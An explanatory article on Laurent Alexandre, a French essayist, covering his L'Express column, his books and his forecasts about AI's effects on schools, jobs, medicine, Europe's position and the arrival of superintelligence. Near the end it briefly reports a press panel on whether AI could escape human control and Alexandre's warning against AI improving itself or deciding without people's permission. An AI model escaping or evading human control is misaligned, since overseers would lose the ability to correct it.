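# Laurent Alexandre's L'Express column on AI, superintelligence and transhumanism

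## What is Laurent Alexandre's L'Express column?

Laurent Alexandre has held a recurring opinion column in L'Express, in which he forecasts for general readers how artificial intelligence will affect human intelligence, schools, jobs and the balance of power between countries. L'Express is a weekly news magazine that Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber and Françoise Giroud founded in 1953, and its outlook is broadly liberal, centrist and pro-European. Alexandre, born in 1960, is a French internet entrepreneur and essayist who trained as a surgeon. He has degrees in medicine, political science, business and public administration, but not in computer science.

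### From surgery to genome sequencing

Alexandre qualified as a urological surgeon but did not practise surgery for long. According to a profile from about 2018 in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, he also studied at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political science, then took an MBA at the business school HEC, and then attended ENA, which at the time trained France's senior civil servants. He did not pursue the administrative career that normally follows ENA. He launched Doctissimo, a health site for the general public modelled on an American medical site.

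Biographies date the site's launch to 1999 or 2000. Claude Malhuret, a doctor and politician, co-founded it with Alexandre, according to the notice for Alexandre's talk *Le recul de la mort*. The media group Lagardère bought the site in 2008 for €139 million, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014). Alexandre received about half of the money, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In 2010 he bought DNAVision, a Belgian DNA sequencing company, and in 2013 he took a stake in the business newspaper La Tribune. He has also invested in start-ups.

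DNAVision gave Alexandre a commercial interest in one of his own subjects. While he ran the company, he was also predicting that parents would have an embryo's whole genome read before birth and act on the result. He told an interviewer, "We have entered the eugenics century," according to *Interview Laurent Alexandre when convenience eugenics is within our grasp*, an article from Gènéthique, a bioethics news service hostile to such screening. In another Gènéthique article, *Could human intelligence be genetically modified before long*, Alexandre appears as president of DNAVision and asks whether medicine should only correct the genetic faults that cause disease or also raise people's capacities, above all brain power. A company that reads genomes would presumably gain if medicine did both. Readers of his pieces on genetics ought to know about this interest, though it does not make his forecasts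 wrong, and he may well have bought the company because he already believed them.

### The terms he uses

Alexandre's argument leans on a handful of technical terms, and French public debate often uses them loosely.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, not just one such as chess. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. The idea of superintelligence appeared in print before that of AGI. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in a survey of the dangers of AI, trace it to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote of "ultraintelligent" machines in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence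 would soon be far behind. An AI could be an AGI and still be well short of superintelligence, so nobody can check a forecast until its author has said which of the two it concerns.

IQ is a score on reasoning tests, scaled so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and about one in forty-four scores above 130. An IQ ranks a person against other people and has no unit of its own, unlike height, which is measured in centimetres. This makes it a poor fit for machines, though some writers apply it to them, including Louadi and Ben Romdhane, who consider the hypothetical IQs of future systems. If scores follow the bell curve even at the extremes, roughly one person in 77 billion would reach 200, and that is several times the number of people alive. Higher scores can convey that a machine is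 very much cleverer than us, but they don't measure anything.

NBIC stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Alexandre treats the four as a single revolution because progress in one helps the others. Cheap genome sequencing, for example, depends on cheap computing. He bases his medical forecasts on this revolution. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, he explained why he expected technology companies to take over medicine and extend life expectancy, eventually to the point of immortality.

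Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. It is also an organised movement, whose supporters created the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and renamed it Humanity+ in 2008. Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) uses these two dates to mark the movement's growing place in public life. Newspapers routinely call Alexandre a transhumanist, though he has sometimes distanced himself from the label.

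### The books

His main books begin with medicine and death and end with a presidential election.

- *La Mort de la mort* (JC Lattès, 2011), "the death of death", on how medical technology will overturn human life.
- *La Défaite du cancer* (JC Lattès, 2014), which Aspen France, a discussion forum that has invited him to speak, lists beside the first as one of his two works of reference.
- *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (Dunod, 2016, new edition 2023), twelve questions on transhumanism, with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier.
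- *La guerre des intelligences* (2017), also from JC Lattès, on AI and the future of education.
- *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* (2019), a short volume of two texts on AI and politics, one by Alexandre and one by Jean-François Copé, a former leader of the French centre-right.
- *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* (2024), the paperback of the 2017 book's successor, with OpenAI's chatbot as its new starting point.
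- *Ne faites plus d'études* (Buchet Chastel, 2025), "stop studying", with the essayist Olivier Babeau, on learning in the age of AI.
- *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* (2026), a co-written book on the French presidential election of 2027.

*La Mort de la mort* made Alexandre's name among people who follow transhumanism. Reviewing a critical history of the movement, Deprez (2020) called the book a classic of French transhumanist literature and complained that the historian never mentioned it, despite quoting *La guerre des intelligences* at length. The complaint reflects a change in how the French public sees Alexandre, who was known until 2017 mainly as the doctor who promised very long lives and has since been known mainly for warning about AI. The cataloguing of his work has shifted too, with the French defence ministry's digital library filing the 2017 book under education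 and the ChatGPT version under social change.

### The column and its place in the magazine

The column is harder to date than the books. Le Quotidien du Médecin's portrait mentions it in the present tense, so it was running by about 2018. FemTech Health's directory entry *Alexandre Laurent* describes him as a columnist at both Le Monde and L'Express during the 2010s. These profiles give no start date or regular schedule, and do not show whether the column was still running in 2026. The geneticist Axel Kahn, who criticised Alexandre publicly in 2018, complained of practically one article a week in praise of transhumanism, but he was counting everything Alexandre published.

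Le Monde had given him a regular space earlier. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective that campaigns against new technology, particularly transhumanism, objected at the time to what it described in *Transhumanisme* as a weekly column. In an October 2023 essay, *Intelligence artificielle & technofascisme*, the collective wrote that the column had run for several years, until 2018, and that Alexandre owed much of his fame to it. The dates are probably right, but the claim about fame deserves more caution because the essay was meant to embarrass Le Monde. Alexandre was already known for Doctissimo, and a recorded lecture in which he raised the prospect of living a thousand years had drawn more than a million views by the time the doctors' newspaper published its portrait of him.

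L'Express was receptive to these subjects before AI became daily news. In 2016 it ran a piece on the philosopher Luc Ferry's book about transhumanism, under a headline announcing that living 300 years would one day be possible. *Transhumanisme*, published in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research organisation, quotes that headline and Alexandre's "death of death" as examples of the same fantasy, and calls him a zealous apostle of the movement.

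Ten years on, many other people write about AI in the magazine. In Berbon's *Décider à l'ère de l'IA*, published in the issue of 26 February 2026, Olivier Sibony, a specialist in decision-making, argues that some models already make better decisions than people do, and that the difficulty is knowing when to delegate to them. A week later, in *Beaucoup de salariés vont devenir des managers d'agents IA*, Landier and Thesmar (2026), economists with a monthly slot, wrote that they expect many employees to become managers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In the 2010s a columnist could stand out just by saying that AI would transform office work, but by early 2026 the magazine's economists were saying it too.

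Few of Alexandre's columns can be read outside L'Express, and his views are easier to follow in his books, interviews and appearances before parliament. These sources cover many of the same subjects as the columns, but they are not evidence of what he wrote in the magazine.

### How he argues

A dispute over life expectancy is a small example of his method. Researchers at IRMES, a French institute for sports medicine, had published a study pointing to a ceiling on how long people live. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une étude absurde selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre*, Alexandre granted that the study was scientifically sound, but said the same of an 1830 forecast that nobody would ever travel overland faster than 70 kilometres an hour, the speed of a galloping horse. He called both absurd because they left out future technology. He did not deny that such ceilings exist, and said that life expectancy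 had stayed at 35 for a thousand years in the Middle Ages.

The horse example is a good answer to anyone who mistakes a trend for a law of nature, but it is much weaker as a forecast. It proves that some limits give way, but one could also use it to promise any lifespan by any date. Predicting which limits will give way, and when, requires evidence about the technology in question.

In his recent statements on AI, Alexandre usually predicts a date and makes a demand of the state. In a podcast interview about the 2026 book, he said that AI would surpass the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027. He called for the dismissal of every senior official who does not understand AI, including ministers, prefects, ambassadors and the heads of education districts. The presidential election is also in 2027, so the forecast also serves as a deadline for voters. The demand depends on the forecast more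 than he acknowledges, because if the date slipped by ten years, there would be time to teach the officials instead of dismissing them.

Alexandre opens with a provocation, often a very blunt one. When the Belgian site 21News asked why he and Babeau had put the word "panic" near the start of their book, he answered that universities were sending children "au casse-pipe", soldiers' slang for being sent to the front to be killed (21News, *Laurent Alexandre*). On 7 April 2026 he and Babeau appeared before a National Assembly fact-finding mission on AI. According to an anonymous summary of a clip from that hearing, on the site Mind Map IA, he told the deputies to "stop the denial" and attacked Luc Julia, a French engineer who helped create the voice assistant Siri, for being too reassuring about what AI can do. The summary is second-hand, but it is consistent with his tone elsewhere.

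Reviewers of Alexandre's book *La guerre des intelligences* noticed the same temperament. The reviewer for Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, recommended the book and found some of its answers well argued, but thought that some of Alexandre's beliefs "border on obsession" and made him repeat himself. A kinder review in the medical journal Hegel, also titled *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), credited him with a solid account of how human intelligence developed, then described his ideas about the future as very personal and based on hypotheses.

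### Where else he publishes and speaks

His most visible outlet online is Atlantico, a French site that describes itself as liberal-conservative. His author page there lists 123 articles, most of them interviews. He was still contributing on 10 September 2026, when the site included him in a panel titled *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète*, on whether AI carries a 10% risk of human extinction. The interview format suits him because it rewards quick, quotable answers and readers don't expect him to cite sources.

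Alexandre's political associations have changed. The collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, drawing on an article in Le Monde of 3 October 2023, describes him as a former supporter of Emmanuel Macron who had since become friendly with Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right Rassemblement National. Bardella was then calling for schools to adapt to AI, much as Alexandre does. The collective is hostile to both men, but there is later evidence of at least some contact between Alexandre and Bardella's side of politics. In 2025 the Patriots for Europe Foundation, linked to the European Parliament group to which Bardella's party belongs, published the proceedings of a colloquium on AI. Alexandre opened the programme with a talk presenting ChatGPT as a tremendous intellectual revolution, then debated the consequences of AI for civilisation with the philosopher Olivier Rey.

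## What does he say AI will do to schools, jobs and nations?

Alexandre bases his forecasts about schools, jobs and nations on a single argument. He made it in *La Guerre des intelligences* in 2017 and repeated it, with ChatGPT as the new example, in a 2023 article for the French political journal *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*. Neither text is part of the L'Express column.

### From cheap machines to unequal people

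Alexandre's argument begins with the price of intelligence. He wrote in the 2023 article that producing an engineer or a radiologist takes thirty years, while educating an AI takes a few hours, so machine intelligence will soon be almost free. The models he had in mind actually took months to train. But once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle, whereas each radiologist must be trained individually.

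Cheap machine intelligence changes what people can earn, because it raises the value of skills used alongside it and lowers the value of skills that compete with it. A lawyer who directs and checks an AI's work may do well, while a clerk who does the same work as the AI will not. In the book, Alexandre proposed replacing IQ with a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence", an idea neuroradiologist Luc Picard described in his review for Hegel. Alexandre also expected the minimum IQ needed to stay competitive with AI to rise considerably from the 2030s.

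Alexandre calls intelligence "the mother of all inequalities" and cites a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with low and very high IQs. Picard notes that Alexandre admits IQ is a mediocre measure but still bases much of his argument on it.

Alexandre says that schools cannot narrow differences in ability, which he attributes mostly to genes, and that they steer children towards the jobs AI threatens most. In one of the book's scenarios, humanity splits in two, and the state pays the less intelligent half a minimum benefit for "cognitive inferiority". He would rather raise people's intelligence biologically than compensate them for lacking it.

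The first step, taken far enough, undermines the third. In the 2023 article, Alexandre gave GPT-4 a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of French people, and said that ChatGPT was gaining three points a month. At that rate it would have reached 287 by December 2026, a score that no test can award. If he is right that machines will outdo nearly everyone, a person with an IQ of 130 will have little advantage over a person with an IQ of 100, because the machine will beat both and cost less. Yet he wrote in the same article that a high IQ is the main defence in the world to come. This could be true for as long as clever people are still needed to direct AI. After that, the inequality to worry about would be between the people who own the machines and everyone else, and raising IQs would do little to reduce it.

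### Is school obsolete?

Alexandre calls school an obsolete technology, and he means it fairly literally. He treats it as a device for passing on intelligence, judges it by its output, and compares its methods to the medicine of 1750. His best evidence in the 2023 article is a French reform that split first-year primary classes in the poorest districts. The share of pupils in very great difficulty fell from 40% to 37% in French and from 40% to 34% in mathematics. Compared with a comparison group, pupils in the split classes gained 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th from the bottom.

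He is right that this is a small return on an expensive reform. But the pupils in the comparison group were at school too, so the figures measure the value of smaller classes, not of school itself. They also don't rule out that better teaching methods could help.

*Ne faites plus d'études*, which he wrote with Babeau, turns the diagnosis into advice for students. 21News, which interviewed him about the book, summarised his programme as self-teaching, very short courses and mastery of AI tools. He said that if he were 18, he would start a company immediately. He also said that today's world is not made for the lazy, and blamed universities for admitting young people who were not clever enough or, worse in his eyes, not brave enough.

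Babeau and Alexandre seem less opposed to formal study than their book's title suggests. Babeau debated teachers from the *classes préparatoires*, the intensive two-year courses that prepare students for the entrance exams of France's selective grandes écoles. According to Video Highlight's *L'IA rend la prépa et les écoles inutiles*, an automated summary of the debate, he said that the book favours learning throughout life and that his own preparatory years had made him curious and rigorous. In a November 2026 interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, Alexandre complained that university leaders were planning the future of French universities without mentioning AI. He wanted them to redesign their courses so that graduates could work with it.

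Olivier Sarfati, who has a stake in the debate because he runs a private preparatory school, told Babeau that preparatory classes teach exactly the skills students now need. Another speaker argued that most 18- to 20-year-olds need constraints and that few can teach themselves as Leonardo da Vinci did. Müller, a trainer who writes a column in the Swiss magazine Le Regard Libre, cites the book and defends school as a place where pupils learn by admiring a teacher and competing with one another. The education scholar Philippe Meirieu describes, without seeming to endorse it, a neater version of the claim that school is obsolete, in which machines would take over instruction and youth workers would handle social life. Müller's point is a good reply to this, since a pupil who admires a teacher may work harder at the lesson.

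Alexandre said on Europe 1 radio in October 2025 that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. *(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative*, a text hosted on a Swiss upper-secondary school's site, objects that he can judge what the chatbot tells him because he studied for years without one. A pupil who starts with the chatbot will not have that training.

The same text relies on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays over four months, some with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some with no tool. The ChatGPT group wrote faster, but 83% of them could not accurately recall what they had written minutes earlier, compared with 10% of those who worked unaided. In a final session, some of the ChatGPT users wrote without it and showed weaker brain engagement, while some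 of those who had worked unaided used ChatGPT and showed a surge in engagement. This fits the idea that people should learn first and use AI afterwards. However, only 18 people completed that session, and writing essays for a laboratory study is quite different from going to school.

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 come closer to testing this, but all three used AI within an ordinary school or university course.

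- Google DeepMind tested its own Gemini tutor in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Eight weeks of teacher-led use raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most.
- Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and resembled those from Khan Academy without the tutor, which students seldom used.
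- Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, worked with 30 instructors at an American university and compared sections of the same course. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The Sierra Leone gain is twice what the split classes achieved in mathematics, although the tests and pupils were too different for an exact comparison. Alexandre could fairly cite it as evidence that AI can teach, though a teacher led the lessons. In Tennessee, students mostly ignored the tutor available to them, which fits poorly with his book's advice to self-teach. The stronger students in Sierra Leone pulled further ahead, which may be both the result most favourable to him and the one he would like least. If that happens elsewhere, AI tutors will raise the average but widen the gap he worries about.

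Other sources give Alexandre some support on universities. Henriot (2026), writing in Le Monde, contends that underfunded French universities still rely on lectures unsuited to AI, while the grandes écoles train students to memorise and to solve standard problems, which machines already do better. That is a serious problem for Sarfati's defence of the preparatory classes. Marianne's *Tout le monde critique Parcoursup* (2026) confirms that a huge number of students fail their first year of higher education. But the magazine blames poor guidance, which sends too few students into vocational courses, and rejects the charge that universities are a factory for the unemployed. Alexandre blames the students' lack of intelligence and courage, but offered 21News no evidence for this in his opening answers. For younger pupils, the Brookings Institution's *Une nouvelle orientation pour les élèves dans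 un monde façonné par l'IA* (2026) concludes after a year's study that the risks of generative AI currently tend to outweigh the benefits, but that schools and companies can still change this.

### "Gods and useless"

In the 2023 article, Alexandre takes the phrase "gods and useless" from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*. The gods are the all-powerful masters of AI, and the useless are people who do not understand the new knowledge economy. Alexandre calls this vision a political nightmare and the label atrocious, and says everything must be done to prevent an aristocracy of intelligence. He attributes uselessness more to the people themselves than Harari does. Harari's term in the book is "the useless class", meaning people whom no employer has any reason to hire because machines do everything they could do. A good understanding of the economy would not save them.

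He applied the same thinking to the yellow vests, or *gilets jaunes*, the protesters who began blocking French roads in November 2018 over a rise in fuel tax. Within weeks, Fillias (2018), in *Gilets jaunes*, quoted Alexandre's remark that AI would "manufacture" yellow vests. Around the start of 2019, Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Médecin that you are a yellow vest when you have more trouble than others in the world of AI and the new economy. He added that in every country the most intelligent people earn more and more, and the less able earn less and less. By 2023 he was using the name for anyone the economy leaves behind, and warned that schools were preparing plenty more of them.

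In these remarks he places the protesters near the bottom of a ranking by intelligence, which many people would find as insulting as being called useless, though he doesn't call them that. In the 2019 interview he asked whether elites had the right to stop yellow vests from raising their children's IQ to get them into Harvard, instead of a vocational diploma course in Barbezieux, a small town in south-western France. He meant the question as a defence of the protesters against the elites, but in asking it he assumed that science should rescue people from taking a vocational diploma in Barbezieux.

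The theory is a weak explanation of the protests. AI had displaced few French workers by 2018, and the protesters were complaining about the cost of driving. In January 2019, Babeau's think tank published a better version that doesn't depend on any claim about the protesters' intelligence. Institut Sapiens (2019) described a society changing from a diamond into an hourglass as jobs in the middle disappeared, and interpreted the protests as the distress of people who used to hold those jobs.

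Alexandre predicted that a social crisis would begin as soon as GPT-5 spread, because the model would compete so strongly with human workers. In the 2023 article, he expected GPT-5 or GPT-6 within eighteen months. OpenAI released GPT-5 somewhat later, in August 2025, and no social crisis over AI broke out in France when it arrived. He also expected AI to merge with robotics and the price of robots to collapse, which would expose manual workers to the same competition. In the 2019 interview, his examples were self-driving lorries and robots that clean hotel rooms.

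Alexandre rejects a universal income as an answer to the crisis. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to finance experiments with one, and Fillias raised the idea in his piece on the yellow vests. Alexandre calls it a nightmare that would park workers from the end of school until they enter Orpea, a French chain of care homes. His objection has some force, since many people want more from work than the pay. But his alternative depends on brain-improving technology that does not yet exist, and a worker who loses a job in 2027 would need help sooner.

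### The doctor's job

Alexandre knows medicine better than any other profession, and his forecasts for it are more specific than his others, but they are inconsistent. Picard reports that the 2017 book predicted orthodontists would disappear by 2030, because an assistant could scan a patient's teeth and software could design a set of cheap transparent braces in minutes. Dentists would keep only the relationship with the client. Doctors would be reduced to the role nurses have now, and the designers of medical software would hold the real power. Picard thought these predictions were probably exaggerated but worth thinking about.

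In the 2019 interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, by contrast, Alexandre said that medicine would remain a fine profession and that AI did not threaten it at all. He said AI would "crush" doctors in fields with plentiful data, such as radiology and laboratory medicine, but that these specialists would keep their jobs and spend their time on coordination, management and research. Where doctors have to decide on little information, he thought AI could not overtake the human brain in the coming decades, because it needed huge amounts of data to learn anything.

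He has been right so far about radiologists' jobs, and more careful than people who expected the specialty to vanish. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. But radiologists' work has not changed as he predicted. They still read scans, often with help from software, and have not become managers of machines that do it for them.

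The other half of the forecast has turned out badly because he was too cautious, which is unexpected for a man with his reputation. The language models that followed learned general patterns from an enormous amount of text, so they can reason about a new patient from a few lines of description, without needing thousands of examples of each new problem. By November 2026 Alexandre was saying that AI already treats patients better than doctors do in some areas. In less than eight years, he had gone from saying "impossible" for decades to predicting that AI would overtake almost everyone the next year, in 2027.

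When France was about to abolish the *numerus clausus*, its cap on the number of medical students, Alexandre also predicted that the doctors of 2040 would be "Dr Bovarys", after the mediocre country practitioner in Flaubert's novel, and would earn twice the minimum wage. He wanted France to have 50,000 outstanding doctors instead, each paid like a graduate of the elite engineering school Polytechnique and leading a team of about ten, including nurses, a data specialist and a social worker. Parliament abolished the cap in 2019 anyway. If doctors' pay does fall, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because by his own account the government was already trying to produce more doctors at lower cost.

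### Data and the decline of Europe

In the same interview, Alexandre argued that national power in AI depends on data. AI learns from huge amounts of data, he said, so the American and Chinese internet companies that own the data will control AI. He named Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and Chinese companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Europe's mistake, in his view, was to think it needed researchers. He said that France could have a million Cédric Villanis, referring to the prize-winning mathematician who had gone into parliament, and they would create no AI without data. On this view, Europe hurt itself by adopting the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

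His example was a melanoma detection system that Stanford University had built with Google's AI. He was probably thinking of a 2017 paper, which appeared in Nature, not in Science as he said. The Stanford team did need a large collection of skin images, so the example supports his point about data. But the team started from a network design that Google had published for anyone to use, and a European hospital with enough images could have done the same.

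Alexandre picked the right countries. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. His theory about data fits the facts much less well. Of the three American companies, only Google was on his list. OpenAI had neither a search engine nor a social network when it built ChatGPT, and it trained its models largely on text from the public web, which a French company could also have copied. It did have excellent researchers and a great deal of money for computers. Alexandre's theory has held up less well than his remark in the same interview that a French plan worth a billion euros would not buy world leadership when others were spending hundreds of billions.

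Privacy law matters more in medicine, where a system that reads scans has to learn from real patients' records. Alexandre's complaint is fair there, though the law allows research on health data under safeguards. The complaint is much less convincing as an explanation of why Europe did not build ChatGPT.

Mistral is the clearest case against him. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023. It was subject to the privacy law and had no stock of user data, but it soon released models that people outside France wanted to use. Skilled researchers were therefore valuable even without such data. However, Mistral has not caught up with the American leaders, and one good company does not disprove a forecast of American and Chinese dominance.

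Chinese models also complicate the forecast. Alibaba, which was on Alexandre's list, makes some of the best, but so does DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Both companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so others can run the models on their own machines. American firms including Airbnb have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in November 2026. In his 2017 book, Alexandre expected the expert systems doctors rely on to be hosted entirely in the United States or China. A French hospital can now download a Chinese model and keep both the model and its patients' records in France, though it would still depend on a foreign company for the next version.

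## When does he expect superintelligence, and what would he do about it?

Alexandre expects AI to overtake almost everyone in 2027 and superintelligence to arrive by 2032. He gave this timetable in a November 2026 interview about his book on the presidential election. The year 2032 is inferred from his statement that superintelligence would arrive during the next president's term, which begins in May 2027 and lasts five years.

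Colombain (2026), in *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*, quotes Alexandre as saying that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans by 2027. In a longer text of the interview, he says "almost all". An AI that surpassed almost all humans could still lose to thousands of specialists, so it would be further from superintelligence than one that surpassed everyone. "Almost all" is the fairer version to use, since it keeps the 2027 forecast separate from his forecast of superintelligence.

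### How the date moved

These forecasts come from a book, an article, interviews and a parliamentary hearing, and none of them from the L'Express column.

| Date | Where | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *La Guerre des intelligences* | The minimum IQ needed to compete with AI will rise considerably from the 2030s |
| Around the start of 2019 | Interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin | For decades, AI will not overtake the human brain where people must decide on little information |
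| 2023 | Article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire | GPT-5 or GPT-6 will arrive within eighteen months, and a social crisis will begin as GPT-5 spreads |
| April 2026 | National Assembly hearing, from a second-hand summary | AI already beats experts at several mental tasks, including programming |
| November 2026 | Interview reported by Colombain | AI will overtake almost all humans in 2027 |

A commenter on an English-language AI safety forum wrote in 2024 that Alexandre did not expect AGI before 2100. The commenter did not quote him, so this is weak evidence, though it would fit what Alexandre told the doctors' newspaper in 2019.

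He changed his mind sometime between that interview and the 2023 article. ChatGPT was released during that period, in November 2022. A year later, he spoke about generative AI at a company congress in Wavre, Belgium. La Libre Eco's *Les hallucinations d’un transhumaniste* (2023) compared the talk to stand-up comedy and called some of his claims particularly excessive.

In the 2026 interview, he gave mathematics as his main example. He said researchers had insisted that AI would never solve high-level problems and were now finding that it could surpass them. He had made a similar mistake about medicine in 2019.

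### The limit he set in 2019

Alexandre based the 2019 limit on AI's need for huge amounts of data to learn anything. Within five years, an experiment on medical advice had put that limit in doubt. Assessors judged a chatbot's answers to patients' questions better and more empathetic than doctors' answers, as La Libre Eco noted in December 2023. A patient's written question contains very little information. But the assessors rated only the answers, and nobody followed the patients to see whether they got better.

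Mathematics is a harder test of his reasoning. According to the podcast episode *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for more than 160 years. Claude could not have learned the solution from its training data, because nobody had one. AI does need a lot of data, but the data need not be about the problem it is solving.

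One could say in his defence that a mathematician can check a proof line by line and discard a thousand bad attempts, whereas a doctor has one patient and may have to act today. The proof therefore weakens the reason he gives more than it weakens his conclusion about medicine.

### Almost all humans by 2027?

Alexandre's 2023 article makes his 2027 forecast harder to interpret. In it, he had already placed GPT-4's verbal IQ above that of 99.989% of French people. By that measure, AI had overtaken almost everyone four years early, so the new forecast must mean something broader. *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* proposes measuring AI's progress by how well it performs, how many different skills it has and how independently it works.

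On performance, 2027 looks late if anything. Generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Claude helped to do it.

The range of skills is a bigger problem for Alexandre. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, responded to the excitement over the Riemann proof by pointing out that current systems still cannot do some physical and practical things that children learn naturally. LeCun thinks language models will not be enough for general intelligence and favours "world models", systems that would learn how their surroundings behave, predict the results of their own actions and plan accordingly.

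LeCun's doubts about planning matter for desk work too, since anyone running a long project has to foresee where each step will lead. His doubts would therefore still be relevant if Alexandre replied that he was talking about intelligence, not about loading a dishwasher.

Small error rates matter most when AI works alone. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and never checks its work, it has only a 54% chance of getting twenty steps right. Good AI agents check their work, which is one reason they can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do best where a test can show whether they have succeeded, and much office work has no such test.

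By the end of 2027, AI will probably outperform almost everyone at most desk work that can be judged right or wrong. It is much less likely to do so reliably at all desk work, and Alexandre's wording would fit either outcome.

### Are hallucinations disappearing?

Colombain reports that Alexandre called hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, AI's main weakness and said they were disappearing. The article gives no figures for this. His claim is most plausible where false statements are easy to catch, as in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language.

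Chatbots are less dependable on the news. In *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, a National Assembly report, Chudeau and Calvez (2026) judged their answers about current events still far from always reliable. A computer has no equivalent way to check current news. Hallucinations may well be becoming rarer, but Alexandre claims more than that.

### The National Assembly and Luc Julia

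The same report is the official record of the fact-finding mission that heard Alexandre in April 2026. Roger Chudeau, a deputy from the Rassemblement National, chaired the mission, and Céline Calvez, from Emmanuel Macron's party, was its rapporteur. They held 63 hearings between December 2025 and June 2026 and questioned more than two hundred people. The Assembly broadcast almost all the hearings live and keeps the recordings online.

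Their chronological list of witnesses puts Alexandre and Babeau at a round table with Luc Ferry, the philosopher and former education minister. It falls between hearings on 2 and 9 April, which fits the 7 April date in the clip's summary. Luc Julia had appeared on his own much earlier, as the third witness, so the deputies had already heard him when Alexandre told them to "stop the denial" and attacked Julia as too reassuring.

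Julia is scientific director of the carmaker Renault and a former vice-president for innovation at Samsung. In January 2019 he published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). ActuIA's short profile *Luc Julia* describes the book as a reply to common falsehoods about AI.

Julia argues that the term itself misleads people. In his view, engineers build tools that are each good at a particular job, and people decide how to use them. His favourite comparison is with a small child, who can recognise a cat after seeing two, while a program needs about 100,000 pictures. He also points out that the program that beat the best human Go players used vastly more power than a human brain and could do nothing else. He concludes that these methods will not produce a machine with an intelligence of its own, and that fears of a machine takeover are science fiction.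 He has also said that a car able to drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, will never exist, because it will always meet situations that nobody prepared it for. He was still critical of the industry's promises in November 2026, when AgoraVox's *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026) took its title from his charge that Musk has been lying since 2014, probably about self-driving cars.

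In early 2019 Julia and Alexandre both thought that AI needed enormous numbers of examples, and Alexandre was telling doctors that this would protect part of their work for decades. Alexandre then changed his mind, and he now has the stronger argument about what AI can do. The cat comparison describes the image-recognition programs of the 2010s well, but a current model can often take on a new task from a written instruction and no examples. Calling the model a tool or statistics does not limit what it can do. Julia is more convincing about promises, since Musk's dates for self-driving cars have slipped by years. Julia's point that people choose how to use AI is also a useful reply to anyone who talks as if the technology decided everything, as Alexandre sometimes does.

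Chudeau's foreword to the report is closer to Julia's view. He accepted that machines now pass on information better and faster than people do, but wrote that generative AI has no cognitive process of its own. He quoted the higher education minister, who had described AI as mathematics, statistics and algorithms. He also wrote that no witness, however enthusiastic, had argued that AI could replace a teacher. Six months before the hearing, Alexandre had said on the radio that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. Either he was milder in front of the deputies or Chudeau played down a disagreement.

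The mission made 26 recommendations. None concerns superintelligence, which was well outside its subject of education and culture. Two of them, regular certification of teachers' AI skills and compulsory AI courses for all students, are related to Alexandre's demand that the state dismiss officials who do not understand AI, but are milder.

### Would he slow AI down?

In September 2026 Atlantico's panel on extinction asked five contributors, including Alexandre, whether AI could become autonomous enough to escape human control. Two months later, in the interview about his election book, he called AI an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He thought it might govern better than politicians in purely rational terms, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He said people should not let AI improve itself without control or make decisions without their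 permission.

His demand for new ministers and officials fits the second limit, because somebody has to grant or refuse permission. He complained that many politicians do not use AI and repeat their advisers' notes. Others, he said, understand what is at stake but do not know how to talk about it, because the subject frightens people and has no simple answer.

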